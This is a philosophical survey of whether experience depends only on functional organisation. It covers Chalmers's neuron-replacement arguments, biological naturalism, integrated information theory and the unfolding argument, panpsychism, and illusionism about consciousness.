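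David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that every possible range of qualities is lopsided. If so, nobody could rearrange any creature's colours without detectable effects. But a duplicate might have an entirely different set of qualities, arranged in the same lopsided way as ours. To rule that out, a functionalist would have to show that the relations among qualities determine what the qualities are, which does not follow from the lopsidedness of colour space.

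## Replacing a brain part by part

Chalmers argues that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious one has exactly the same experiences. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance. If he is right, the laws of nature rule out a silicon duplicate that feels nothing, or that sees blue where we see red, even if we can conceive of one.

Intuitions about odd materials had led to a stand-off, so Chalmers turned to two thought experiments in which surgeons gradually replace a brain. He uses them to argue that anyone who rejects the principle has to accept something very implausible, though he does not offer them as proofs.

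### One neuron at a time

Suppose that Robot, a silicon duplicate of a conscious person, has no experience because silicon is the wrong material. The fading qualia argument then runs as follows:

1. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same job. Converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and turn its output back again.
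2. They replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can signal to each other digitally, so they need converters only where they meet the remaining neurons.
3. They continue until no neurons are left. The result is a copy of Robot.
4. The functional organisation stays the same throughout, so the patient always behaves as he would have without the surgery.
5. He has rich experiences at the start and, by assumption, none at the end. So his experience must either disappear suddenly or fade gradually.

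If experience disappeared suddenly during the replacement, replacing a single neuron with a chip would remove a whole field of experience, and surgeons could turn the experience on and off by switching between the two. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with such a jump. Any particular point for the jump, such as 25 or 50 per cent silicon, would also be arbitrary.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses an attempt by Sebastián and Martínez to make a sudden loss less strange. They let H stand for the vividness of experience and L for a quantity that depends on the number of active neurons, and suppose that:

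dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

When L is 0, vividness can stay steady at 1. As L falls to −0.25, the steady level drops to about 0.71. If L falls any further, the only steady level is 0, so the experience dies out. Mogensen replies that we have no reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. Even if it did, vividness would still pass through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it fell.

Experience might fade over many replacements. Chalmers imagines a patient called Joe, about halfway through the series, at a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, but Joe sees pale pink and murky brown. He hears the shouting crowd as a distant rumble, and feels a slight twinge where he would have had a throbbing headache. Because his organisation has not changed, he still exclaims at the bright colours and complains about the noise. If having a belief is a matter of function, he also believes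 that his experiences are vivid, so he is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he experiences.

Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Experience fades when people fall asleep, but they don't keep functioning as if they were awake. People with blindness denial say they can see when they probably have no visual experience, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's. In every familiar case, conscious beings who are rational and paying attention can judge their own experience fairly accurately. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience probably never faded, and that Robot is conscious too.

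John Searle describes a patient whose neurons are being replaced by chips. The patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice report a red object. He would not be mistaken about his experience. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could be his horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would do if he saw normally and felt no horror, and Searle is unlikely to say that the chips produce the belief that he is going blind. Searle's description therefore makes sense only if beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works.

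Chalmers allows that experience could fade by degrees as neurons are replaced, but he objects to what the halfway stages would be like. His argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, which concludes that a single grain is a heap because removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being one. But he does not assume, as the puzzle does about grains, that replacing one neuron never makes a difference.

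The same reasoning applies to a population whose members take over the work of individual neurons. Chalmers imagines them taking over one another's tasks until one person does them all and keeps written records of each neuron's state. He thinks this system would have the same experiences as long as the causal organisation survives, although the person keeping the records would not share them.

### Switching between two circuits

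The fading argument does not rule out inverted qualia. If a person sees red where their silicon duplicate sees blue, the patients in between might see shades of purple. They could still experience a difference wherever they reported one, so, unlike Joe, they would not be wildly wrong about their experience.

Chalmers's dancing qualia argument deals with this case by dividing the surgery into ten equal steps. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one step must produce a change big enough for a person to notice. Just before that step, the patient sees a red apple. Surgeons build the silicon circuit for that step, install it beside the neurons it copies, and add a switch that determines which of the two affects the rest of the brain.

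When they flip the switch to silicon, the patient becomes almost identical to the system after the step. By assumption, his experience is now noticeably different, say of a blue apple instead of a red one. If they flip the switch repeatedly, his experience alternates between red and blue. But the rest of his brain gets the same signals either way, so he shows no surprise and reports no change, even if he is staring at the apple. Chalmers thinks it extremely implausible that someone's experience could change so much without their being able to notice.

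In 1995 Chalmers considered this the stronger argument. It works against absent qualia as well as inverted ones, because there must also be a noticeable step somewhere between vivid experience and none. It also seems stranger to miss a sudden change in one's experience than to be constantly mistaken about a faded one. According to Mogensen, Chalmers had come to regard the fading argument as the stronger by 2010.

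The dancing argument leaves some small gaps. It cannot rule out an inversion between two dark reds so similar that ten unnoticeable steps connect them, or one at the edge of the visual field, where the patient is not paying attention. Surgeons also could not plug a much faster or slower circuit into a working brain, so a difference in speed might still affect experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for experience to depend on something other than organisation only in these cases.

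*Let's Dance!* (van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, 1998) raises the more serious objection that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. The paper calls the system with the original visual cortex CarboBob and the one with the silicon cortex SiliBob. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, but it does not follow that either sees red turn into blue. To see that, SiliBob would plausibly have to remember how the apple looked a moment earlier. If people remember colours with the same circuits they use to see them, SiliBob will remember a blue apple, and nothing will seem to have changed.

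This considerably weakens the dancing argument, because it explains why even an attentive patient would miss the change. Chalmers can reply that the molecules in everyone's neurons change constantly without affecting what the neurons do. If experience could depend on such details, our own colour experiences might be changing now, and we could not rule this out by saying that we would have noticed. But someone who thinks that experience requires living cells can answer that a neuron with some new molecules is still a living cell.

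### What would follow if the arguments worked

Shoemaker's argument from self-knowledge was meant to show that absent qualia are impossible. Chalmers claims only that they are naturally impossible. He thinks fading and dancing qualia are coherent ideas, however unlikely.

Someone might deny that these cases are coherent, perhaps because a quality that its owner could not notice would not be a quality of experience. Even then, the arguments would show only that if one system has an experience, every system with the same organisation has it too. To conclude that Robot is conscious, we also need to know that some brain with Robot's organisation has experiences. Chalmers knows this about his own brain because he has experiences, not because he deduced it from a description of his neurons. So he can consistently use these arguments while denying that anyone could deduce experience from function.

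The arguments also apply only to fine-grained duplicates, so they do not imply that a machine that shares only a person's executive structure is conscious. They do not show which features of a brain's organisation matter for experience.

### Whether to trust the half-replaced patient

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed gradual replacement as an actual test of whether silicon can support experience. In her Chip Test, a person has parts of their brain replaced with silicon chips, one at a time, and checks by introspection whether any experience is missing. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test has an "audience problem". It is unnecessary for people who already believe that a silicon brain would be conscious. Those who doubt this think that a silicon brain could falsely claim to be conscious, so they have little reason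 to believe the same claim from someone whose brain is mostly silicon.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, applies this to Joe. The doubter trusts what the patient says before the surgery and distrusts what Robot says after it. The doubter could extend the trust forward along the series or the distrust backward, and Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to prefer either. Insisting that introspection is infallible would not help, because the doubter could then ask whether Joe is introspecting or merely producing the same words.

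Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe could be mistaken. Suppose, as a simplification, that the brain has an introspection module, which checks for red experience by querying the visual areas. Surgeons have replaced those areas with chips, and no red experience occurs there. The module still receives its usual answer, because the chips send exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent. Similarly, if a device in front of a red tree converted its red light to green, a person with good eyesight would judge that the tree was green, and nobody would find the mistake surprising.

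Chalmers's best reply is that he relies on the generalisation that rational, conscious beings are not hugely mistaken about their experiences, and not on Joe's testimony. If Robot has no experience, it is not an exception, because it is not conscious, but Joe would be an exception, since anyone who says that his experience has faded must agree that he still has some. Alex Popescu made a related point in a comment on Schwitzgebel's earlier post, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2022). Popescu thought that opponents who regard introspection as infallible, and who accept that Joe is conscious, would also accept that he really introspects.

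This explains why one might treat Joe and Robot differently. But the generalisation is based on people without chips in their brains, and Schwitzgebel's story about the module gives a reason to expect it to fail in Joe. In a 2023 book, Block also denies that Joe is free of pathology, on the grounds that Joe's introspective processes are misfiring. Chalmers says these processes work as well as anyone's because they have the same organisation, but part of their disagreement is whether that is enough for accurate introspection.

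The doubter therefore has to accept that people with altered brains can misjudge their own experience. This counts against the doubter's view but doesn't make it absurd. Schwitzgebel grants that it would be more elegant if every patient in the series were conscious and correctly believed that they were, which is a fairly weak reason to favour Chalmers's principle.

Chalmers predicts that if he underwent the dancing qualia experiment, he would report a constant red and become even more convinced that experience depends on organisation. But he would make the same report whether or not his experience changed, so the report would not be evidence for either view.

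### A brain without a sharp boundary

Mogensen tries to avoid both the sudden disappearance and the fading of consciousness while keeping the idea that conscious people can judge their own experiences. He compares Joe's brain to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the pedestal still holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else.

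Suppose that the experience of watching the game is a certain overall pattern of brain activity, in the way that water is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity. Mogensen describes the series like this:

- Early on, the patient definitely has the vivid experience.
- Around the middle, it is indeterminate whether he has that experience, and he definitely has no other.
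- Near the end, he definitely has no experience.

Nobody in this series definitely mistakes a dull experience for a vivid one. We also cannot truly say of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the patient's experience.

Philosophers who think that vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries would have to accept that one neuron makes the difference. Mogensen offers them an analogy in which someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing less each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. An experience might likewise keep its content until the state that carries it is gone.

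If surgeons replace all the neurons for vision first, we might expect Joe to hear the crowd but see nothing, and he would be badly mistaken when he praised the uniforms. Mogensen therefore assumes that the activity for hearing is conscious only as part of an overall pattern that binds the senses together. Joe then sees and hears everything as long as this pattern counts as brain activity, and experiences nothing once it definitely does not. People who go blind from damage to the visual cortex can still experience sound because their overall pattern is still brain activity, although it lacks visual information.

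Mogensen admits that both assumptions are controversial. The assumption about vagueness is hard to reject without begging the question against biological views, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague. An opponent could more fairly reject the assumption about overall patterns, which Mogensen calls neural holism. But Chalmers himself accepts, with some caveats, that the parts of an experience depend on the whole. Some who reject this think that activity confined to the visual areas can be conscious without being available for report. If they are right, even people with nothing wrong with them may fail to notice their own experiences.

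A functionalist should press Mogensen on the stage at which Joe sees normally with a silicon visual system. If chips can support visual experience as long as enough neurons remain elsewhere, it is hard to see what those neurons contribute that more chips could not. Mogensen can answer that they make the whole system count as a brain. But whether a mixed system counts as a brain, like whether a half-gold statue counts as bronze, seems to depend largely on how we use the word, whereas whether someone is in pain does not. This is a good reason to doubt Mogensen's picture, though it will not persuade someone who already believes that experience is a kind of brain activity. Mogensen shows that such a person can consistently resist the fading argument, but gives little independent reason to share their belief.

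### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

Both of Chalmers's thought experiments require a chip that affects the rest of the brain exactly as a neuron would. In *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book manuscript, Schwitzgebel summarises the philosopher Rosa Cao's reasons for doubting that anyone could make one:

- The speed of a neuron's signals depends on the lengths of its branches, and small differences in timing can have large effects.
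- Its membrane contains tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond differently to different chemicals.
- Nitric oxide passes through the membrane and acts on structures inside the cell.
- Blood flow and the supporting glial cells also influence what the neuron does.
- Many changes build up inside the cell without immediately making it fire.

Schwitzgebel concludes that only another biological neuron could probably match all of this.

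Chalmers had replied to more general doubts about feasibility by pointing out that artificial limbs already exist. He saw no reason in principle why artificial neurons could not. His principle states only that if a person had a duplicate, the duplicate would have the same experiences. If silicon cannot do what neurons do, there are no silicon duplicates for the principle to cover.

This reply preserves the principle but makes it much less useful. If only neurons can do what neurons do, the principle may be true but have no implications for machines.

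A functionalist can argue that the copy need not be so exact. One commenter on the forum page for an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2024), *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, noted that human brains are noisy and vary a good deal. Small errors in a chip might then be harmless if they did not accumulate. Chalmers also requires only enough detail to determine how a system is disposed to behave, and some of a neuron's chemistry may not affect that. This is the best answer to Cao, but it depends on how much of the chemistry does affect it, which philosophers cannot settle by thought experiment.

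Schwitzgebel offers another reason to think that experience does not require neurons like ours. He argues that the universe probably contains other species that communicate and plan as richly as we do, and that it would be a suspicious coincidence if only those with our neurobiology were conscious. This argument does not rely on artificial neurons or introspection. But these species would presumably not be functional duplicates of us, and they might all share some biological feature that chips lack. The argument therefore supports the view that experience can occur in some other materials, but does not show that functional organisation is enough for it.

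## What experience might need besides functional organisation

If a silicon duplicate of a person felt nothing, the person's experience would depend on something the duplicate lacks. Biological naturalists think this is life, or some process found only in living things. Supporters of integrated information theory think it is a certain kind of physical wiring, and panpsychists think it lies in the nature of matter itself. Chalmers thinks the duplicate would have experiences too, but only because the laws of nature link experience to anything with the right organisation.

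### Living matter

The philosopher John Searle thought that a computer simulation of a brain would not produce experience, just as a simulation of a stomach does not digest food. On his view, which he called biological naturalism, brains produce experience through particular biological processes, much as stomachs digest food with acids and enzymes.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, reply that some simulations do reproduce what they simulate. A simulated calculator, for example, really adds. A simulation keeps the abstract relations among a thing's states and leaves out the material. Those relations are enough for addition, but a storm also needs air and water. Searle's comparison therefore works only if experience is more like a storm than like addition, which is the point in dispute.

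Searle accepted that another material could produce experience if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he did not identify those powers, so his view gives no reason to expect experience from one chemical process rather than another.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, one of Chandaria's co-authors, has a more specific proposal. A brain has to keep blood sugar, heart rate and much else within safe limits, but it cannot observe them directly, so it has to predict them and correct its predictions as signals arrive from the body. Seth thinks we experience these predictions as feelings and moods, which are pleasant or unpleasant depending on how well the body is coping. An ordinary computer has no comparable need to keep itself alive.

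This helps explain why feelings are good or bad, but not why feelings exist at all. The body also corrects its blood pressure all day without our noticing, so self-regulation cannot be enough for experience. Seth does not claim that it is. He defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, but not necessarily all of them, as quoted in Christian de Weerd's review of the view for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

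We could therefore know how an animal regulates every part of its body and still ask why any of that regulation feels like something. De Weerd notes that biological naturalists don't have to answer this question. Some claim only that the actual laws of nature make certain biological properties necessary for experience, and even a dualist could agree with that.

Block now has another reason to take biology seriously. In humans, functional roles always occur together with the biological mechanisms that fill them, so we cannot tell from the human case which of them experience depends on. The "meat hypothesis", as he calls it, is that the mechanisms matter as well as the roles. Chandaria and colleagues report that he finds some support for it in comb jellies, which may have been the first animals. At one stage of their lives, their neurons signal to one another electrically, with chemical synapses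 only where the nervous system meets its surroundings. Comb jellies are not strong candidates for consciousness, and all the animals that are strong candidates use chemical signals between neurons.

This is weak evidence, since it comes from one branch of the animal kingdom. It is also possible that chemical signalling mattered only because it allowed more complex nervous systems to evolve, in which case a functionalist can explain the pattern equally well.

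The biologist Nick Lane has suggested a mechanism that would distinguish cells from computers. A cell keeps about 150 millivolts across a membrane five nanometres thick. When it runs short of food or oxygen, the electric field changes, and thousands of proteins in the membrane change shape together. The cell thus senses its condition by physically changing, without having to take a measurement and compute a response. Lane thinks feeling began this way. But explaining why the proteins change shape does not explain why the change should feel like anything to the cell.

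Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, try to avoid the gap by treating experience as basic and life as its outward sign. But they use "experience" for the whole process of staying alive, which continues in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, when there may be nothing it is like to be the organism. Bekkers and Ciaunica do not explain how the living process gives rise to felt experience.

### Integrated information theory

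Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, starts from experience, whereas most theories start from the brain. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that IIT lists features that every experience supposedly has, then works out what a physical system would need in order to match them. One of these features is that every experience is a unified whole, so the present state of a conscious system must carry information about the system's own past and future that its parts, taken separately, do not.

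The theory measures this with a quantity called φₛ. A region of matter is conscious only if its φₛ is greater than that of every overlapping region. The way all the parts of the region constrain one another is called its cause–effect structure, which the theory identifies with the content of the experience. Another quantity, Φ, is the sum of the integrated information in this structure and is meant to measure the amount of consciousness.

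According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Chandaria and colleagues describe a network of four units, connected by feedback, with a Φ (IIT's measure of integrated information) of 391.25. A computer of 117 units produces the same outputs, but its Φ is below 6, so under IIT the two differ in consciousness.

A functionalist could accept this result, because the computer gets its outputs by a different method and so is not a functional duplicate of the network. A simulation of every neuron in a brain is a harder case. Chalmers thought even one person keeping written records of each neuron's state could preserve the brain's experiences. IIT's supporters look instead at the computer's physical parts, which mostly pass signals along in sequence, and expect a very low Φ.

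### The unfolding argument

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) describes a small machine that helps explain the main objection to IIT. The machine has two parts, X and Y, and it outputs the state of X.

- X is on at the next step exactly when Y is on now.
- Y is on at the next step exactly when either X or the input, but not both, is on now.

If the input comes on for a single step, the machine runs like this:

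| Step | Input | X (output) | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

X and Y keep each other going, so the output blinks long after the input has stopped. Suppose we need the machine for only these five steps. An engineer could build five copies of X and five of Y, one pair for each step, and let each pair set the next. Signals in this "unfolded" machine never return to an earlier part, yet it gives the same outputs as the original for every five-step series of inputs.

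The detector of sustained inputs described earlier already has this one-way, or feedforward, form. According to IIT, a feedforward system is never conscious.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, use this kind of construction against IIT and other theories that identify consciousness with a causal structure:

1. For any network with feedback, some feedforward network gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
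2. Scientists find out what people are conscious of from their reports and other behaviour.
3. The two networks would give the same reports and behave in the same way.
4. Measurements of what happens inside them cannot settle which is conscious, because the link between inner activity and consciousness is what scientists are trying to discover.
5. So no experiment could show that the network with feedback is conscious and the other is not.

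They conclude that a theory that distinguishes the two networks is either false or unscientific.

Defenders of IIT replied that the unfolding argument assumes a functionalist view. According to the blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they also think it fair to use what we know about the inside of a human being to judge whether something else is conscious.

The fourth step seems too strict. Scientists have sent magnetic pulses into people's brains and recorded the electrical response at the scalp. In conscious people, the response spread widely and varied from place to place, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stayed local and uniform. Doctors now use this measure to assess brain-injured patients whose behaviour leaves it unclear whether they are conscious. If measurements of what happens inside a system could never count as evidence, this practice would make no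 sense. Ruling out such evidence would also undermine most rival theories, since what happens inside a system matters in those theories too.

But these experiments support IIT only loosely. Barrett and colleagues think the results fit other theories about equally well. They add that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has calculated it for one. The experiments therefore link consciousness in humans to widespread and varied brain activity, but they don't show whether an unfolded network would be conscious.

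In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) object that integrated information theory (IIT) implies that experience has no causal effects. If a system without experience can give the same reports as one with it, we apparently cannot trust reports of experience. But IIT relies on such reports to list the features that every experience has.

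This resembles Shoemaker's argument against absent qualia, and Block's reply about mousetraps applies here too. Feedback in a human brain could help cause the person's reports even if an unfolded network could produce the same reports without feedback. So IIT allows experience to have effects in us, although its supporters cannot rely on reports from unfamiliar systems.

The unfolding argument is also a problem for functionalists who think inner organisation matters. The unfolded machine has ten parts where the original has two, so its functional organisation differs in Chalmers's sense. Kanai and Ma add that the two machines respond differently to interference. Holding down one part of the original keeps Y off throughout, but the unfolded machine requires holding down five.

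### Does IIT close the gap?

IIT's supporters have tried to explain why visual experience is spatial. According to the theory, in a grid of neurons where neighbours affect each other, only connected groups contribute to the cause–effect structure, and these groups overlap in the same way as spots in the visual field. In a chain where each unit affects only the next, the structure has a direction, which supporters match with the felt flow of time. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) says that the structure alone accounts for the content of the experience.

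This gives a reason why a grid should go with seeing space rather than with smelling gasoline, which is more than most theories offer. But it assumes that the structure is experienced at all. Someone could accept that the overlaps match and still wonder whether there is anything it is like to be the grid.

In *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal*, Mindt (2021) argues that integrated information theory (IIT) is not subject to Chalmers's claim that structure cannot explain experience. Mindt previously thought it was, but now thinks that Chalmers considered only extrinsic structure, which an outside observer could describe. IIT concerns intrinsic structure, which a system has for itself.

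In integrated information theory (IIT), the phrase "for itself" can mean two things. If it means that the system's parts affect one another, an outside observer can describe this too, since researchers calculate the cause–effect structure from the probability that each state leads to each other state. If it means that the system experiences its own structure, the theory has assumed what it was supposed to explain. IIT's supporters can still say that experience is identical to the structure, as water is to H₂O, even if nobody could deduce that identity.

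### The nature of matter

Russellian monists accept that physics describes only what matter does, and suggest that the properties underlying this behaviour give rise to experience. The philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Mind and Being*, favours panpsychism, the view that experience is present in the basic stuff of the universe. He nevertheless calls himself a materialist, because he thinks that experience is wholly physical. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

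1. Experience is real.
2. If one thing emerges from another, it must depend on it completely, as the liquidity of water depends on molecules that are not themselves liquid.
3. Experience could not depend in this way on anything wholly non-experiential.
4. So the basic stuff from which our experience arises must already involve experience.

Strawson does not argue for the third premise, and materialists who think pain is a brain process will reject it. He instead asks them why they believe in anything non-experiential. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks physics has shown that electrons lack experience, since physics describes only what electrons do. But this limit of physics is not evidence that electrons have experiences.

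Panpsychists also have to explain how small experiences combine into larger ones, which philosophers call the combination problem. In 1890, William James gave the example of twelve people who each think of one word of a sentence. Nobody is thinking of the whole sentence, however closely they stand together. Billions of particles in a brain might likewise each have a tiny experience without the person feeling anything like a headache. Strawson acknowledges the problem, but considers it less extravagant to derive human experience from simpler experience than from something with no experience.

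Even if panpsychism explains where experience comes from, it may not let us deduce that a particular brain as a whole has any. We can apparently conceive of the brain's smallest parts having experiences without the whole having any, just as we can conceive of a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience.

IIT avoids the combination problem by denying that the smaller experiences exist. As long as the whole brain has the greatest φₛ, no part of it has an experience of its own. Putnam's rule against swarms of bees was similar, but it always attributed experience to the bees rather than the swarm, whereas under IIT the experience belongs to whichever is more integrated. Barrett and colleagues admit that introspection does not make IIT's principle obvious, but they consider it a reasonable assumption.

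Panpsychism also does little to settle whether silicon duplicates would be conscious. Chips and neurons consist of the same kinds of particles, so both would have the basic ingredients of experience. A panpsychist still has to say which arrangements of particles produce a unified mind, and could answer that any arrangement with the right functional organisation does.

### Laws that link organisation to experience

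Chalmers compares experience to electric charge. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism with the mechanical laws they had, so they accepted charge as a basic property with its own laws. Chalmers thinks scientists should treat experience the same way and look for basic laws that connect it to physical processes.

Chalmers accepts that such laws would leave the explanatory gap open. The laws could also attach experience to biological states rather than functional organisation, so he needs his arguments about replacing neurons to show that organisation is what matters.

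Levine thought it odd that a basic law should apply only to something as complicated as a brain. Chalmers can avoid this objection, because he regards the principle about functional organisation as a consequence of simpler laws. In 1995 he speculated that these laws might concern information, so that even a thermostat, which processes very little, might have a very simple experience. This makes the laws more like those of physics, but it brings his view close to panpsychism.

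### How much can "function" include?

Chandaria and colleagues arrange theories by how much two systems must have in common before their experiences must be the same:

| Level | What the systems must share | Example of a view |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Outputs for every input | Behaviourism |
| Computation | The steps that lead from input to output | Computational functionalism |
| Intrinsic causal structure | The way their physical parts constrain one another | IIT |
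| Organism | The way they regulate and maintain themselves | The weaker form of Seth's view |
| Organism and environment | The way action and perception affect each other | Alva Noë's theory of perception |

In Noë's theory, seeing a tomato involves knowing how its appearance would change if we walked around it. Chandaria and colleagues call all five levels functional. They treat claims about carbon, electromagnetic fields or Block's "meat" as limits on what can fill the roles at a given level.

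They also show that the estimated probability of consciousness depends as much on how people divide their confidence among the levels as on how they read the evidence. In their illustrative calculations for current language models, it ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8.

Kanai and Ma defend a kind of functionalism that uses the third level. They argue that a simulated brain would have the same experiences as the original if experience depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organisation and the computer running the simulation really has that organisation. A film of a brain lacks this organisation, because changing one frame does not alter the next. A computer's memory cells might have it if changing one altered what happened next in the same way as changing the corresponding part of the brain would.

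They acknowledge that their conclusion follows almost immediately from their definitions. The important question is whether the first condition is true. They leave open whether organisation constitutes experience or is only connected to it by a law.

IIT's supporters usually count a computer's hardware components as its relevant parts, whereas Kanai and Ma allow larger or more abstract units if these make a real difference to how the system behaves. Kanai and Ma also accept that one system might support experience at several scales at once. But they have no rule for choosing the right scale, so we cannot yet use their theory to determine whether a particular simulation is conscious.

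Kanai and Ma say that if metabolism, electromagnetic fields or quantum effects turn out to matter, they belong in the organisation that a simulation must reproduce. But if we count everything that matters to experience as part of the organisation, no discovery could show that organisation is not enough, so a functionalist has to say in advance what can vary without affecting experience.

A reasonable test of whether a requirement is functional is whether it specifies what something does or what it is. By this test, regulating its own energy supply to avoid breaking down is a functional requirement, since a robot might meet it, but containing carbon is not. Block's proposal is harder to classify. He thinks that experience may require cells to release chemicals into the surrounding fluid, though he does not insist on the particular ions found in our neurons. Chemical release is a realiser when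 we describe how neurons exchange signals, but it is a role when we describe how chemicals carry those signals, because different chemicals could fill it.

Most biological requirements therefore become functional if we describe them in enough detail. The properties that Russellian monists propose do not, because they are defined as whatever underlies everything matter does. The test does not apply to the stronger form of Seth's view, which holds that what living matter does cannot be separated from what it is.

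Adding detail to a functional account does not make experience any easier to deduce from it, but it may change which systems we expect to be conscious. If only living cells could do everything that neurons do, functionalists and biological naturalists might agree that no computer has experiences. They would still disagree about why, because functionalists would think the cells matter only for what they do.

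## Explaining why we believe we are conscious

A zombie would talk about conscious experience just as we do. Chalmers imagines his zombie twin, who has no experience but writes chapter after chapter about the mystery of consciousness, praises deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie materialists. Only the processes in the twin's brain can explain why he writes what he does. But Chalmers's brain contains exactly the same processes, so they seem to explain what Chalmers writes too.

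This is awkward for anyone who thinks that function leaves experience out. They think so because they know they have experiences, yet an account of why they are so sure apparently need not mention experience at all. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement. By "judgement" he means what he and his twin share when both say "I am in pain", which is a functional state that leads them to say certain things and draw certain inferences. The paradox arises from four claims:

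1. Every physical event has a physical explanation.
2. Judgements about experience are functional states, so they follow from the physical facts.
3. The physical facts do not entail a priori that there is any experience.
4. We know that we have experiences.

The first two claims imply that our judgements about experience have a physical explanation. If the third is also true, someone could understand that explanation completely and still be unable to tell whether we had any experiences. It is then hard to see how our judgements could amount to knowledge.

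Memory does not raise the same problem. A neural account of why a driver avoided a certain road might never use the word "memory", but it would still describe the memory, because the neural facts would entail that the driver remembered the roadworks. Anyone who accepts the third claim cannot say that a neural account describes experience in this way.

Type B materialists accept the third claim too. They can say that pain makes people complain, because they think pain is the physical process that causes the complaints. But this explanation would work equally well for someone who didn't know that the process was pain.

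### Acquaintance

Epiphenomenalists hold that physical events cause experiences but that experiences cause nothing. This is odd but acceptable for most behaviour, since nerve signals can explain why a person pulls their hand off a hot stove. It is harder to believe that the pain plays no part in the person's saying that it hurts.

Some dualists avoid epiphenomenalism by holding that experience affects the brain. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) points out that this does not entirely remove the puzzle. If a non-physical experience carried out a computation and passed the result to the brain, we could explain what the person said by describing the computation, without mentioning that an experience performed it.

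Shoemaker used a similar worry about self-knowledge to argue that absent qualia are impossible. Chalmers replies that our knowledge of experience does not depend on what experience causes. My belief that there is a table here depends on a causal chain, so it could be false. A brain in a vat might have the same visual experiences with no table present. But such cases always keep the experiences the same. Chalmers thinks there is no comparable case in which everything seems the same to me and I have no experience, because my experience is part of how things seem.

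Chalmers concludes that experience itself justifies our belief that we are conscious. In his view, anyone who has an experience is "acquainted" with it, and so has evidence that a zombie lacks. A zombie would also claim to be acquainted with its experience, but he thinks this shows only that other people cannot tell it from a conscious person. Acquaintance is more basic than belief, so a distracted person can be acquainted with an experience and still misjudge it.

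Frankish (2016) objects in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* that acquaintance could have no psychological effect. To report, remember or reason about an experience, a person must represent it, and representations can be wrong. Any certainty that acquaintance provides would therefore never extend to what the person thinks or says.

This is a serious problem for epiphenomenalists. If experience has no effects, acquaintance with it presumably has none either, so an epiphenomenalist would have defended acquaintance in the same words without being acquainted with anything. They might still have the evidence, but it would not be why they wrote the defence. *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) also treats acquaintance as the key to understanding consciousness, but admits that it is unclear how acquaintance could supply data for a theory.

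### Illusionism

Illusionists reject the fourth claim. They hold that phenomenal properties only seem to exist. Frankish compares the options for explaining experience to those of someone confronted with apparent psychokinesis, or moving objects by thought. That person could revise physics to allow for it, try to explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Dualists take the first approach to experience, most materialists take the second, and illusionists take the third.

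Illusionists therefore need a functional explanation only of our conviction that we have something a functional account leaves out, not of experience itself. This is more promising because a conviction, at least in the sense in which a zombie could have one, is itself a functional state.

Dennett, the best-known illusionist, compares consciousness to the icons on a computer screen. A folder icon helps people to organise their files, although there is no folder inside the machine. Introspection might similarly give us a simplified picture of our brain states that is useful but inaccurate. Frankish thinks that what we take to be the simple feel of red is really a complicated physical state that introspection misrepresents. He thinks that having an inner life consists in representing our sensory states to ourselves and reacting to them in countless ways, so he does not conclude that we are "dark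 inside", as people usually imagine zombies to be.

Many materialists accept a weaker view, on which experience is real but lacks some of the features it seems to have, such as being private or impossible to describe. Frankish doubts that anything we could properly call a "feel" remains without these features. Chalmers agrees that the weaker view does little to solve the hard problem, because we can ask why pain feels like anything without assuming the feeling is private or indescribable.

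To show that we could be wrong about experience, Frankish imagines a creature that has phenomenal properties but no inner representations of them. It could not report them, remember them or care about them. He infers that we too must be aware of our experiences through representations, and we cannot use introspection to check whether introspection is accurate. Someone who believes in acquaintance can accept that reports require representations but deny that all awareness does. But they must then explain how awareness without representations affects what we think.

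### The meta-problem

The "meta-problem" of consciousness, as Chalmers calls it, is to explain why we think there is a hard problem. He counts it among the easy problems, because saying "consciousness is hard to explain" is behaviour. A solution must not mention experience. People who believe in experience need a solution as much as illusionists do.

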